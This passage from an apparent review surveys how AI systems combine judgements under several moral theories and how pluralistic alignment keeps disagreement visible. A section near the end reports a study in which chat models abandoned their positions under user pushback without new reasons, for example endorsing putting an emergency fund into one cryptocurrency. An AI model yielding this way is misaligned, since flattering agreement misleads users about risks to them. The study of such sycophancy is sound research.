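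They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge a sample. The combined verdict matched the students' own judgements on 14 of 16 pairs of actions, against 13 for Delphi. The students thought nearly every separate output was right by its own theory. On the harder ETHICS test items, though, the deontological model scored only 59.4% and the virtue model 50.9%, weaknesses that can be found because each framework is judged separately.

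All three students said that Delphi and the combined system would not help an expert, and two said the same for a non-expert, because neither system gives reasons. The team had expected the separate scores to serve as a kind of explanation. But a user who sees that an action scored 0.3 under deontology knows where the verdict came from, not which duty the action breached.

This experiment used three separate models. A single framework-conditioned model, such as Zeng and Mai's labelling tool, could replace them, with its probability of "acceptable" under each framework as the score. Steps one to four would stay the same, and the engineer would have only one model to store and update. But because the three judgements would come from the same weights, they might share mistakes, and the five-point gain might shrink.

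The same weights may not suit every case. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes credences that vary with the context, and shows that maximising expected choiceworthiness can then violate the weak Pareto principle, under which an action that every theory ranks above another should be preferred. Suppose two actions score 10 and 9 under one theory, and 2 and 1 under another. If the first theory has a credence of 0.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second, the totals are 2.8 and 8.2, so the second action wins even though both theories rank it lower. This can't happen when the credences are the same for both actions.

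### Fanaticism

A moral theory can decide the outcome even when one has almost no credence in it, if the values it assigns are large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person lies in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the left-hand door. A utilitarian prefers the left-hand room, where the robot would save two people on average. Under the example's version of deontology, the robot has a near-absolute duty to the person it can see.

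| Choice | Utilitarian score (credence 0.99) | Deontological score (credence 0.01) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory with 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

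Normalisation prevents the problem in this example. The deontological scores shrink to −2.22 and −0.22, the utilitarian ones become −2 and −4, and the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues reject this solution because they think the large numbers represent how strong the obligation is, and their proof assumes that all the scores are already on a common scale. As with actions A and B, the dispute is over whether a theory's spread of scores carries moral information. Anyone who believes it does must accept some risk of fanaticism, while rejecting that view means giving full weight to theories that are nearly indifferent between the options.

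Szabo and colleagues propose two other rules. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme scores at each end, up to a chosen share of credence, before averaging. Trimming 10% removes the deontological scores here, though a theory with 11% credence could still dominate. The weighted median is the middle score when scores are weighted by credence, and it is never fanatical. It selects B in the earlier table without any normalisation. However, a theory with more than half the credence always determines the result, however high the stakes are under the other theories. Szabo and colleagues lean towards moderate trimming as a compromise.

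The problem is less severe for scores from a language model. If every framework's score lies between 0 and 1 and the scores aren't normalised, a theory with 1% credence can move the gap between two actions by at most 0.01, so it can change the ranking only when the actions are nearly tied. But then no score can represent an absolute prohibition, because high enough scores from other frameworks could outweigh even a 0 for torture.

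A prompt in *MET* (2026), a system for multilingual moral reasoning, has a language model choose its own rule for handling moral uncertainty. The options include maximising expected value and "maximin", choosing the least harmful outcome. Szabo and colleagues' version of maximin ignores credences and picks the action whose lowest score is highest. They prove that it is also fanatical for every k. Anyone who relies on being able to inspect the weights would need to know which rule the model had picked.

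### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament instead of adding scores across theories. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and then vote, each for one option. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to make deals with a minority.

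Delegates can reach a compromise by trading votes. Suppose theory X has 70 of 100 delegates and theory Y has 30. Options A, B and C score 10, 1 and 6 under X, and 1, 10 and 6 under Y. A has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 7.3 against 6 for C. In the parliament, without a deal, A would have a 70% chance of being chosen and B a 30% chance, giving an expected score of 7.3 under X and 3.7 under Y. If Y's 30 delegates agree to vote for C in return for 30 of X's doing the same, C would have a 60% chance and A 40%. Both sides would gain, because the expected score would rise to 7.6 under X and 4.0 under Y.

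A real lottery could still pick an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord therefore stipulate that the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome while they bargain, but that the option with the most votes wins. The delegates can be misled because they are imaginary and never find out.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, a diner choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of animals such as pigs also counts but not that of clams, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Following her most credible theory leads to the pie. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible leads to the clams, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. Expected choiceworthiness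 would probably give the same result, but unlike the parliament, it requires someone to put a number on how much worse a forbidden meal is than a dull one.

The moral parliament also resists fanaticism, because a theory gets no extra delegates for treating every case as an emergency. But its choices can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Newberry and Ord think such cycles are close to unavoidable in a method that resists fanaticism. Bundling many decisions into one session reduces the problem but makes the outcome harder to work out.

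In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an Automated Moral Parliament with deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical delegates, each made of three models. A generator writes an answer, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores every result from 0 to 1. To discourage modifiers from merely pleasing the other delegates, the design gives a bonus for a winning edit only if the edit also scores well under the modifier's own theory. The final answer is the one with the highest credence-weighted sum of raw scores, so the delegates bargain only through the editing.

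Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, with scores that people had chosen for each theory, and asked them to score 20 more in the same way. The summed squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, compared with 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6 when the models gave one score for all three theories. This comparison favours the separate scores, because one number cannot match three different targets and the models saw no examples before giving single scores. The error that remains in the separate scores is more informative. It is about 0.22 to 0.25 per score on a scale from 0 to 1, which could reverse the order of A and B in the earlier table.

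The prototype shows that one model can score answers under several theories on request, but also that much depends on the target scores. For example, the answer that it is wrong to harvest prisoners' organs was given 0 for utilitarianism, though many utilitarians would condemn the practice because of the fear it would spread.

### Training a model to do the combining

The systems so far combine the judgements with a formula or a vote. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues at IBM (2024) trained a model to combine them. They started from one open chat model with 12 billion weights and made five versions of it, one for each of the original moral foundations. A classifier trained on human moral labels scored each version's answers for its foundation, and reinforcement learning raised that score.

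The share of answers that conformed to the chosen foundation rose in every case. Loyalty gained most, from 74.4% to 98.2%, and fairness went from 85.2% to 92.4%. But the same classifiers supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from answers that the classifiers score higher but that are no more loyal or fair.

A sixth model, the aggregator, takes the question, the five answers and a "moral profile", a list of numbers for how strongly the user holds each value. The team trained it on 91,000 examples to reproduce answers that people had judged against those values. It scored highest on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, ahead of general chat models that were prompted but not trained for the task. ROUGE is a poor test of whether two answers express the same values, since "it is fine to lie" and "it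 is not fine to lie" differ by one word.

The aggregator can write a fluent answer that draws on several values, which a weighted sum cannot do. But this design loses much of the appeal of separation, because nothing guarantees that the aggregator follows the user's weights, even though they are visible as inputs. Dognin and colleagues report no test of whether changing the profile changes the answer accordingly. Running several large models at once also takes a lot of memory, which they list as a limitation.

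### Frameworks as sensors

The system nearest to one model with several frameworks is AMULED (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026), which trains a software agent in simple simulated worlds. One language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplies all the moral judgements. Given a description of the situation, it assigns each available action a degree of belief under consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. The preprint, *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025), includes the prompt, which specifies a framework by a list of credences, such as 1.0 for consequentialism and 0.0 for the rest. The combined beliefs become a reward used to train a separate small network to choose actions.

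The team combined the beliefs with a method that engineers use to merge readings from several sensors. The method is based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence. When each source spreads its belief over single actions, Dempster's rule multiplies the sources' beliefs in each action and rescales the products to sum to 1. If one framework gives two actions 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the products are 0.42 and 0.12, which rescale to 0.78 and 0.22. Because both frameworks favour the first action, the combined belief in it is higher than either framework's own.

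The rule can give poor results when frameworks conflict sharply. Suppose the beliefs in three actions are 0.99, 0.01 and 0 under one framework, and 0, 0.01 and 0.99 under another. Only the middle action has a product above zero, so it receives all the belief, although it has almost no support from either framework. AMULED therefore measures the conflict first. For two sets of beliefs m₁ and m₂, the conflict is H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂), where H is entropy, which measures how spread out the beliefs are. The conflict is zero when the two sets are identical. AMULED then gives less weight to frameworks that conflict with the rest.

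Down-weighting outliers is a serious drawback for anyone who wants balance, because a minority framework loses influence exactly when it disagrees. That framework may account for something the others leave out, whereas down-weighting makes sense for thermometers because an outlier is probably broken. The calculation also determines the weights, so nobody sets them in advance.

In one of the two test worlds, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk. Along the way, it should soothe five crying babies and not wake six sleeping ones. Dubey and colleagues trained the agent 50 times for each setting.

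| Source of the moral reward | Crying babies soothed | Sleeping babies woken | Steps to the milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| Dempster–Shafer combination | 4.9 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 4.7 | 0.9 | 14.0 |
| Average belief | 4.0 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Care ethics alone | 5.0 | 0.6 | 14.0 |
| Hand-written reward | 5.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |

Moral feedback from a language model clearly changed the agent's behaviour. The elaborate method of combining scores did better than averaging, but a majority vote came so close to it that the differences could be chance, and care ethics alone did at least as well. In the second world, a driving game where the agent rescues stranded grandmothers, the two methods again had similar numbers of rescues and collisions, and the majority vote needed fewer lane changes. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a small Llama model raised collisions from 2.0 to 16.1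 per run, a far larger effect than any change of voting method.

As with the commonsense items, these tasks have answers that all the frameworks can accept, such as not waking a sleeping baby. The frameworks' scores differed partly because the language model reasoned badly about space. It sometimes described a sleeping baby to the right, explained why disturbing it would be wrong, and went right anyway. AMULED shows that one model can supply judgements under several frameworks to a combining rule, but not that the rule handles real moral conflict fairly.

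### A distribution over theories

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe each case by three numbers, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, but do not combine them into one verdict. The numbers sum to 1, so each case is a point in a triangle with one theory at each corner. They call this triangle a normative ethics simplex. A case near the middle draws on all three theories.

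The numbers record which theory best fits the reasoning in a story. Although they look like credences, they don't measure how likely a theory is to be true or show what it recommends. A story about a promise to a dying friend could score as strongly deontological whether the narrator kept the promise or broke it. Using these numbers as weights in expected choiceworthiness would give the most weight to whichever theory a story's wording brings to mind.

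The team collected 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 narrower theories such as rule utilitarianism, Stoic virtue ethics and contractualism. The language model DeepSeek V3 produced the three theory scores, and also wrote extra cases where the team could not find enough real ones. A set of smaller classifiers then combined these scores with the text and with facts about each case, such as who was harmed and how badly. The classifiers identified the right narrow theory 88.9% of the time, or 85.6% without the theory scores. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 90 cases and, if so, including the scores led to three more correct answers. Some of the accuracy may also come from patterns in how DeepSeek writes when asked for a case about a given theory.

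Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not resolve conflicts between theories but picks the theory that fits best. They consider its uncertainty useful because cases with no clear best fit could go to a person. The number of these cases depends on the system's settings. The team applied a standard adjustment that sharpens a model's probabilities, which cut the average entropy from 1.66 to 0.61, so the amount of disagreement the system shows depends partly on the engineers' choices. The model's confidence in its first choice exceeded 70% in only about 15% of cases, so a threshold at that level would send the remaining 85% or so to a human judge.

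## Keeping moral disagreement visible: proposals for pluralistic alignment

When a system refers a hard case to a person, it has to explain why the case is hard, which it can't do with scores alone. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, the study of how to build AI for people whose values differ, want the model's answer to show the moral disagreement.

### The case against a single verdict

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that differences between people, which standard training treats as noise, are information. In the earlier white lie example, the 100 minority labels are evidence that some people object, rather than failed attempts to measure one true opinion.

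Ignoring such objections harms some people more than others. Sorensen and colleagues cite studies in which language models expressed views that leaned male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. A model that can't be steered away from that outlook is less useful to anyone who doesn't share it. It may also change what its users think, because moral advice from models affects people's own judgements. Models often give this advice confidently, even though they contradict themselves from one occasion to the next, and millions of people may be exposed to the same slant when they consult the same assistant.

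None of this requires relativism, the view that no moral system is more correct than another. Value pluralists hold that several values can be correct and still conflict, as honesty and kindness sometimes do, but they can also call cruelty wrong. The argument against giving a single verdict therefore applies only to questions on which reasonable people disagree, and someone has to decide which questions those are.

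### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has dementia and keeps asking when her mother, who died two years ago, will be home. She asks whether she should tell him that her mother is at the shops.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones. A correct answer is one that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or that a large part of the population would agree with. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. A model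 M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning its response includes every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones.

Steerable pluralism gives the model a second input, an attribute a from a set A that might contain moral frameworks, single values or groups of people. The output M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a for every a in A. The framework-conditioned judgements described earlier are an example, where A contains utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics.

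Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer y to a prompt x with the same probability as a member of a population G would: P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x).

The table shows what the daughter would receive, with invented figures for the population.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model has besides the question | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Nothing | One reply setting out three views, with reasons: comfort him with the lie, gently change the subject, or tell him the truth |
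| Steerable | An instruction to answer as a deontologist who rejects all lying | Don't say she is at the shops; ask him to talk about her |
| Distributional | A population in which 60% would lie, 25% would change the subject and 15% would tell the truth | One of the three answers, picked at random with those chances |

Only the Overton reply shows the daughter that people disagree. The distributional model gives her a single verdict, and someone would have to ask it many times to discover the spread of views. This makes it poorly suited to giving advice but useful for research, such as trying out a survey before paying people to answer it. The Overton reply, however, can leave out the fact that one view is four times as common as another.

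### Whose judgements set the standard

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. They argue that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose judgements define success. These can be the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band.

They show why with a small calculation, which can be applied to the dementia question. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger group would tell the lie. A model that swaps the two groups predicts 20% for the older and 80% for the younger. It correctly predicts 50% for everyone together, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

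Of the 70 works, 29 named both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to measure against. Some tested more than one combination, which gives 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only four for Overton. All four Overton entries used a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work on whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. An answer that most people in one country would rule out may be ordinary opinion in another, so the range of views a model has to cover depends on which group decides what is reasonable.

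### One model that names the values at stake

To produce an Overton reply, a model has to identify the considerations that bear on a case. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues trained a single model, Kaleido, to list these considerations and judge the case by each one.

The team filtered 1.3 million queries that visitors had typed into Delphi's public demo, kept 31,000 situations, and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each one. GPT-4 also explained each item's relevance and labelled the item as supporting the action, opposing it, or possibly either. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the action and the friend's well-being supports it. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 items.

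Annotators checked a tenth of the dataset, and all three approved of 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the labels for support or opposition. The team also asked them to add anything GPT-4 had missed, which they did 0.35% of the time. This is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because thinking of a missing value takes more effort than leaving a box empty. For a second check, the team recruited 613 Americans from varied backgrounds, including minorities whose views a model might overlook. The team found no statistically significant differences between groups in how far they agreed with the lists, but the sample included nobody outside the United States.

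Kaleido is a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 3 billion weights, which the team trained on four tasks at once:

- generating a value, right or duty for a situation
- judging whether a given value is relevant
- judging whether it supports or opposes the action
- explaining the connection.

For a new situation, the full system generates 100 candidates, discards those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. Small changes in the situation can change the result. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent might count for or against the kiss. Adding that Marco doesn't agree makes consent count against it, and adding that Marco is sick makes health relevant.

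When crowdworkers compared these lists with GPT-4's, they preferred the list from the 3-billion-weight Kaleido 55.5% of the time and the list from the 11-billion-weight version 58.3% of the time. Length explains part of this preference. GPT-4 listed seven items on average and Kaleido about eight, and when the team limited Kaleido to five, its win rate fell to 39%. The smaller Kaleido and GPT-4 were about equally accurate in judging whether a value supports or opposes an action, at 92% and 93% respectively.

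The relevance scores are Kaleido's weakest part. Kaleido learned them by distinguishing the values GPT-4 had listed for a situation from values taken from other situations, so they measure how likely GPT-4 would be to mention a value. Their correlation with the share of people who called a value relevant was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Kaleido can also give a verdict, calculated as V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a), where R is the relevance of value v to action a and V(v | a) is how far v supports or opposes it. In the dementia case, suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and opposes the lie, the father's comfort has 0.8 and supports it, and his right to know has 0.3 and opposes it. The total is 1.2 against the lie and 0.8 for it. A user who thinks honesty matters less when someone can't retain the truth can set its weight to zero, and the verdict becomes 0.8 for and 0.3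 against. However, honesty and the right to know overlap, so the formula wrongly counts part of the same objection twice. The system removes items that are worded alike, but different words can express much the same concern.

Kaleido was far behind Delphi at making moral judgements. It matched 77.9% of the ETHICS labels in the Norm Bank and 48.2% of the Social Chemistry ones, against 86.2% and 78.0% for Delphi, which had trained on that collection. Kaleido was better at recognising disagreement. The team measured how evenly its verdict was split and used this to separate 680 ambiguous dilemmas from 687 clear ones with 81% accuracy, although Kaleido had never trained on that task. A model that can detect contested cases could answer easy questions plainly and keep the Overton reply for the hard ones.

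### Small models for separate communities

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) leave the main model unchanged and connect it to several small ones. They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, an open chat model, using news for one copy and Reddit material for another from each of the left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the user's question, and how the system uses those comments depends on the kind of pluralism.

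For an Overton reply, the large model reads all six comments and combines them into one answer. For a steered reply, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that comment. For a distribution, it reads each comment separately and produces a set of answer probabilities dᵢ for each one, which the system combines as a weighted sum, d = Σ wᵢdᵢ. The weights wᵢ sum to 1 and can represent each community's share of the population, such as the proportion of registered Democrats.

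The table gives the results with ChatGPT as the large model. The middle column is for ChatGPT with an added instruction to reflect diverse values.

| Test | ChatGPT alone | With an instruction | With six community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: share of the values in ValuePrism that the answer covered | 19.3% | 17.0% | 29.0% |
| Steerable: accuracy in judging whether a named value supports or opposes an action, or either | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
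| Steerable: match with the most common survey answer in a US social group | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distributional: distance from national survey results (0 is a perfect match) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The community models improved results on every test, but asking ChatGPT to be pluralistic made two of the four results worse. When people compared the Overton answers, they preferred the combined system's 62.9% of the time and those from ChatGPT instructed to be pluralistic 17.1% of the time.

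The first two rows deserve less weight than the last two because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in ValuePrism, so accuracy there means agreement with another language model. The last two rows compare the system with real survey respondents, and the gain in matching US groups is only about three points. Even the best Overton answers left out 71% of the listed values. With a version of ChatGPT without the usual post-training, the distance from the national surveys was smaller still, at 0.274, which suggests that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers.

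Attaching a community model doesn't guarantee that its view reaches the user. Only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in the final answer, and about a third of the answer's sentences came from none of them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that in systems of this type, the weights can't help a community that has no model, though Feng and colleagues can at least add one. Adding a model trained on Asian cultural material reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding an African one reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya.

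These results support using seven models together, including six small ones that each represent a single political outlook. They don't show that one set of weights could represent all six outlooks. Kaleido uses one set of weights to judge by many values, but those values come from lists generated by GPT-4 and don't represent any particular community.

### Looking for values that both sides find wiser

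In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that much moral disagreement disappears when people explain what they care about. They object to averaging and voting because both ignore context and prevent moral learning. A parent of twelve children and a single person in a city may disagree only because their lives differ, and a vote would discard what each of them knows.

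They define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second reflects a value. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has five steps.

1. A participant chooses a difficult question that someone might put to a chatbot and says what the chatbot should consider. An interviewer running on GPT-4 asks follow-up questions. If the participant begins with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to.
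2. The interviewer turns the answers into a values card, a short list of things to attend to in such a situation. The participant edits it until satisfied.
3. GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards in which one might improve on the other, and writes a story about a person who moves from the first value to the second.
4. Each participant reads three of these stories and decides whether the person became wiser. A value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because it clarifies what mattered in the old value or balances it with something else.
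5. Where a majority agrees, the team draws an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The arrows form a moral graph, and PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, finds the leading values for each context.

PageRank takes indirect comparisons into account. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score, even though nobody compared D with B.

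In the daughter's case, one person's card might be about sparing her father pain and another's about never deceiving him. Both people might accept a third card as wiser, about finding out what he is missing when he asks for his wife, perhaps company or reassurance, and offering him that.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The participants chose among three questions about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. After merging duplicates, the team had 85 values joined by 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements.

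Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the method, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph after seeing one value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. The team also ran deliberations modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project in which members of the public propose and vote on principles for a model. Participants in those deliberations gave lower ratings on every question about legitimacy. Some principles from that kind of vote are too vague to settle anything, such as an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

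The method may also give more weight to relevant experience. The team found 60 conversations with participants who had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is one value on one topic, so it shows little more than that the effect is possible.

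Participants could say whether they felt represented by the process but not by a model's answers, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. The trial also didn't test whether people in countries with very different cultures would converge. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem like a gain in wisdom, which may have persuaded people who would otherwise have seen only a change of mind. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing a second group the same two values with a story in the opposite direction would help measure it.

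The agreement may also be narrower than it sounds. The three questions are about how a chatbot should respond to someone, and people who disagree about whether abortion is wrong can still agree that a frightened girl needs patience and a wiser person to talk to. That agreement is valuable for an assistant, but it does not resolve their disagreement about abortion. The method gives no recommendation for conflicts that no third value can settle, and for these Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate personalised models or an ordinary vote.

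### Guidance, flattery and popular error

The daughter has to say something to her father this evening, and an answer that lists three views may seem to leave her with the same problem. The participants in the American trial had similar doubts. One part of their graph records agreement that helping users put their own understanding into words is wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

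Sorensen and colleagues' *Roadmap* allows an Overton answer to be a single connected reply and suggests adding how much support or certainty each view has, though it notes that models are bad at expressing this. A good reply could explain that the lie may calm her father, that he may feel betrayed if he finds out, and that changing the subject avoids both risks until he asks again. She can then apply what she knows about him. This defence works for advice but not for a machine that has to act, such as the firefighting robot, which must enter one of the two rooms however many views it can describe. Such systems still need a rule for combining judgements.

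Showing several views also carries a risk of false balance, in which a model invents a defence of something indefensible. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten plainly bad actions and ten plainly good ones. It produced nothing in favour of the bad actions or against the good ones. These extreme cases are an easy test, though, and views with some supporters but little merit are harder to handle. Wu and Bodhwani propose using two measures together. Coverage is the share of supported views that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of views in the answer that people support. If people support three views and a model lists those three plus two that people don't support, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 60%. Measuring validity therefore shows when a model has raised its coverage by listing as many views as possible.

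Another complaint about steering is that it gives users the answers they want to hear. A deontologist who asks for deontological advice and a utilitarian who asks for utilitarian advice will each have their views confirmed. One reply is that a reader who requests the Kantian view of a case is no more flattered than a student who opens a book by Kant, as long as the answer makes clear whose view it is. The complaint is much stronger when the model infers the user's outlook and adopts it without saying so.

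Steered answers can also be caricatures, because a model told to answer as a member of a group may exaggerate whatever it associates with that group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore distinguish movement from fidelity. A changed answer shows only that the model responds to the group's name, so researchers have to check fidelity by comparing the new answer with what members of the group really think. They also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a faithful model would barely change its answers to them.

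Matching a population is open to the same objection that Talat and colleagues raised against Delphi: where a prejudice is common, an accurate copy of public opinion will contain it. Sorensen and colleagues accept this and suggest limiting the answers to a reasonable range. This would work, but it gives up some of the accuracy that distributional pluralism is meant to provide, and it returns the power that the method was supposed to spread among the population to whoever sets the range. Wu and Bodhwani instead separate two jobs. A model that estimates public opinion should report any prejudice unaltered, while a model that advises people may give more room to neglected arguments, provided its makers say so. This seems the better reply, since a historian or pollster needs the uncorrected figures and the daughter doesn't.

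### Disagreement under pressure from the user

All three definitions cover a model's answer to a question but not its response when the user pushes back. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that pluralism most often fails when users push back. Chat models learn from human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can agree with a progressive in one conversation and a conservative in the next. Its answers cover the whole range of opinion across conversations, but each user sees only the opinion they already hold.

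In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns that such a fund should be stable and easy to withdraw. The user replies that this is too cautious and asks for confirmation, without giving any new reason, and the model endorses the plan. The two replies together contain both caution and confidence, but the user ends the conversation with the model's approval.

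Vishwarupe and colleagues ask three things of a model replying to pressure. It should acknowledge that its own view is partial (scoping), name the conflict with other reasonable views (signalling), and change its position only because of new evidence, a new argument or a value nobody had considered (repair). They score a conversation by averaging S × G × R over the replies to pressure. S (scoping) and G (signalling) are each 1 or 0. R (repair) is 1 for a change based on reasons or for standing firm with an explanation, 0.5 for a mixed case, and 0 for giving in. Because the terms are multiplied, a reply that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

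The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 short conversations and GPT-4o on 100 of them. Three outside annotators coded the replies. Both models are now well behind the best available.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that were based on reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
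| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The first row is the most informative because the users in these conversations never offered new evidence or arguments. Some changes in the models' positions may still have been harmless, since the user's original claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations. Both models kept their positions most often on questions with checkable facts and gave way most on personal and professional matters, which usually include moral advice.

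The other rows are less reliable. After a pilot in which annotators disagreed too often, the team told them to count doubtful cases as giving in. That instruction would raise the figures for giving in, yet Vishwarupe and colleagues describe them as a minimum. Claude's average score of 0.21 is also hard to reconcile with the score's definition. A reply without scoping scores zero, and only 11.6% of Claude's second replies had any, so the average over all the conversations couldn't exceed 0.116. Either the 0.21 leaves out many conversations or there is an error somewhere. The tendency to give in looks real, but its size on this scale is uncertain.

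Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with their own measure, since somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason. If a model deferred to a user's experience of caring for a dying parent, an annotator who accepts only published research would say that it gave in, while another would call that experience a proper reason to reconsider. The researchers suggest reporting scores under several stated standards. That would make the choice of standard visible, as explicit credences do for moral theories, without settling which standard is right.

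### OpenAI's guidance for its models

Developers of commercial assistants have to take a position on these questions, if only by default. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

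OpenAI's revised guidance follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises each. Faithfulness, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting agency means strengthening their ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to everyone affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

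Of the three kinds of pluralism, faithfulness to intent favours steering within limits that OpenAI chooses, and human agency favours telling people about the other reasonable options. These two aims could conflict in the daughter's case. If she asks only for a convincing way to say that her mother is at the shops, her intent is clear, and the most faithful response is to help her word it. A response that supports her agency would also mention that some families find it kinder to ask about the mother than to explain her absence. Care also means considering the father, who is affected by the answer but has no part in the conversation.

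Worked examples are the easiest way to learn how a model should weigh these values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that many of the new examples in the spec don't teach a model what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict, because in each of them several considerations all point to the same answer. Mowshowitz considers the revision close to the previous version in philosophy and thinks most of the line edits are improvements.

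## Whether the datasets capture the frameworks they name

Moral datasets can have the weakness Mowshowitz sees in OpenAI's examples. If a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would all give an item the same label, a correct answer doesn't show which of their views, if any, a model has learned.

All three positions depend on the datasets capturing distinct moral frameworks. Merging datasets broadens a model's outlook only if their labels reflect different outlooks. A vote among frameworks is worth little if the deontological vote doesn't follow from deontology. And a reply that sets out several views misleads the user if it only restates one view in different terms.

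### What the ETHICS labels measure

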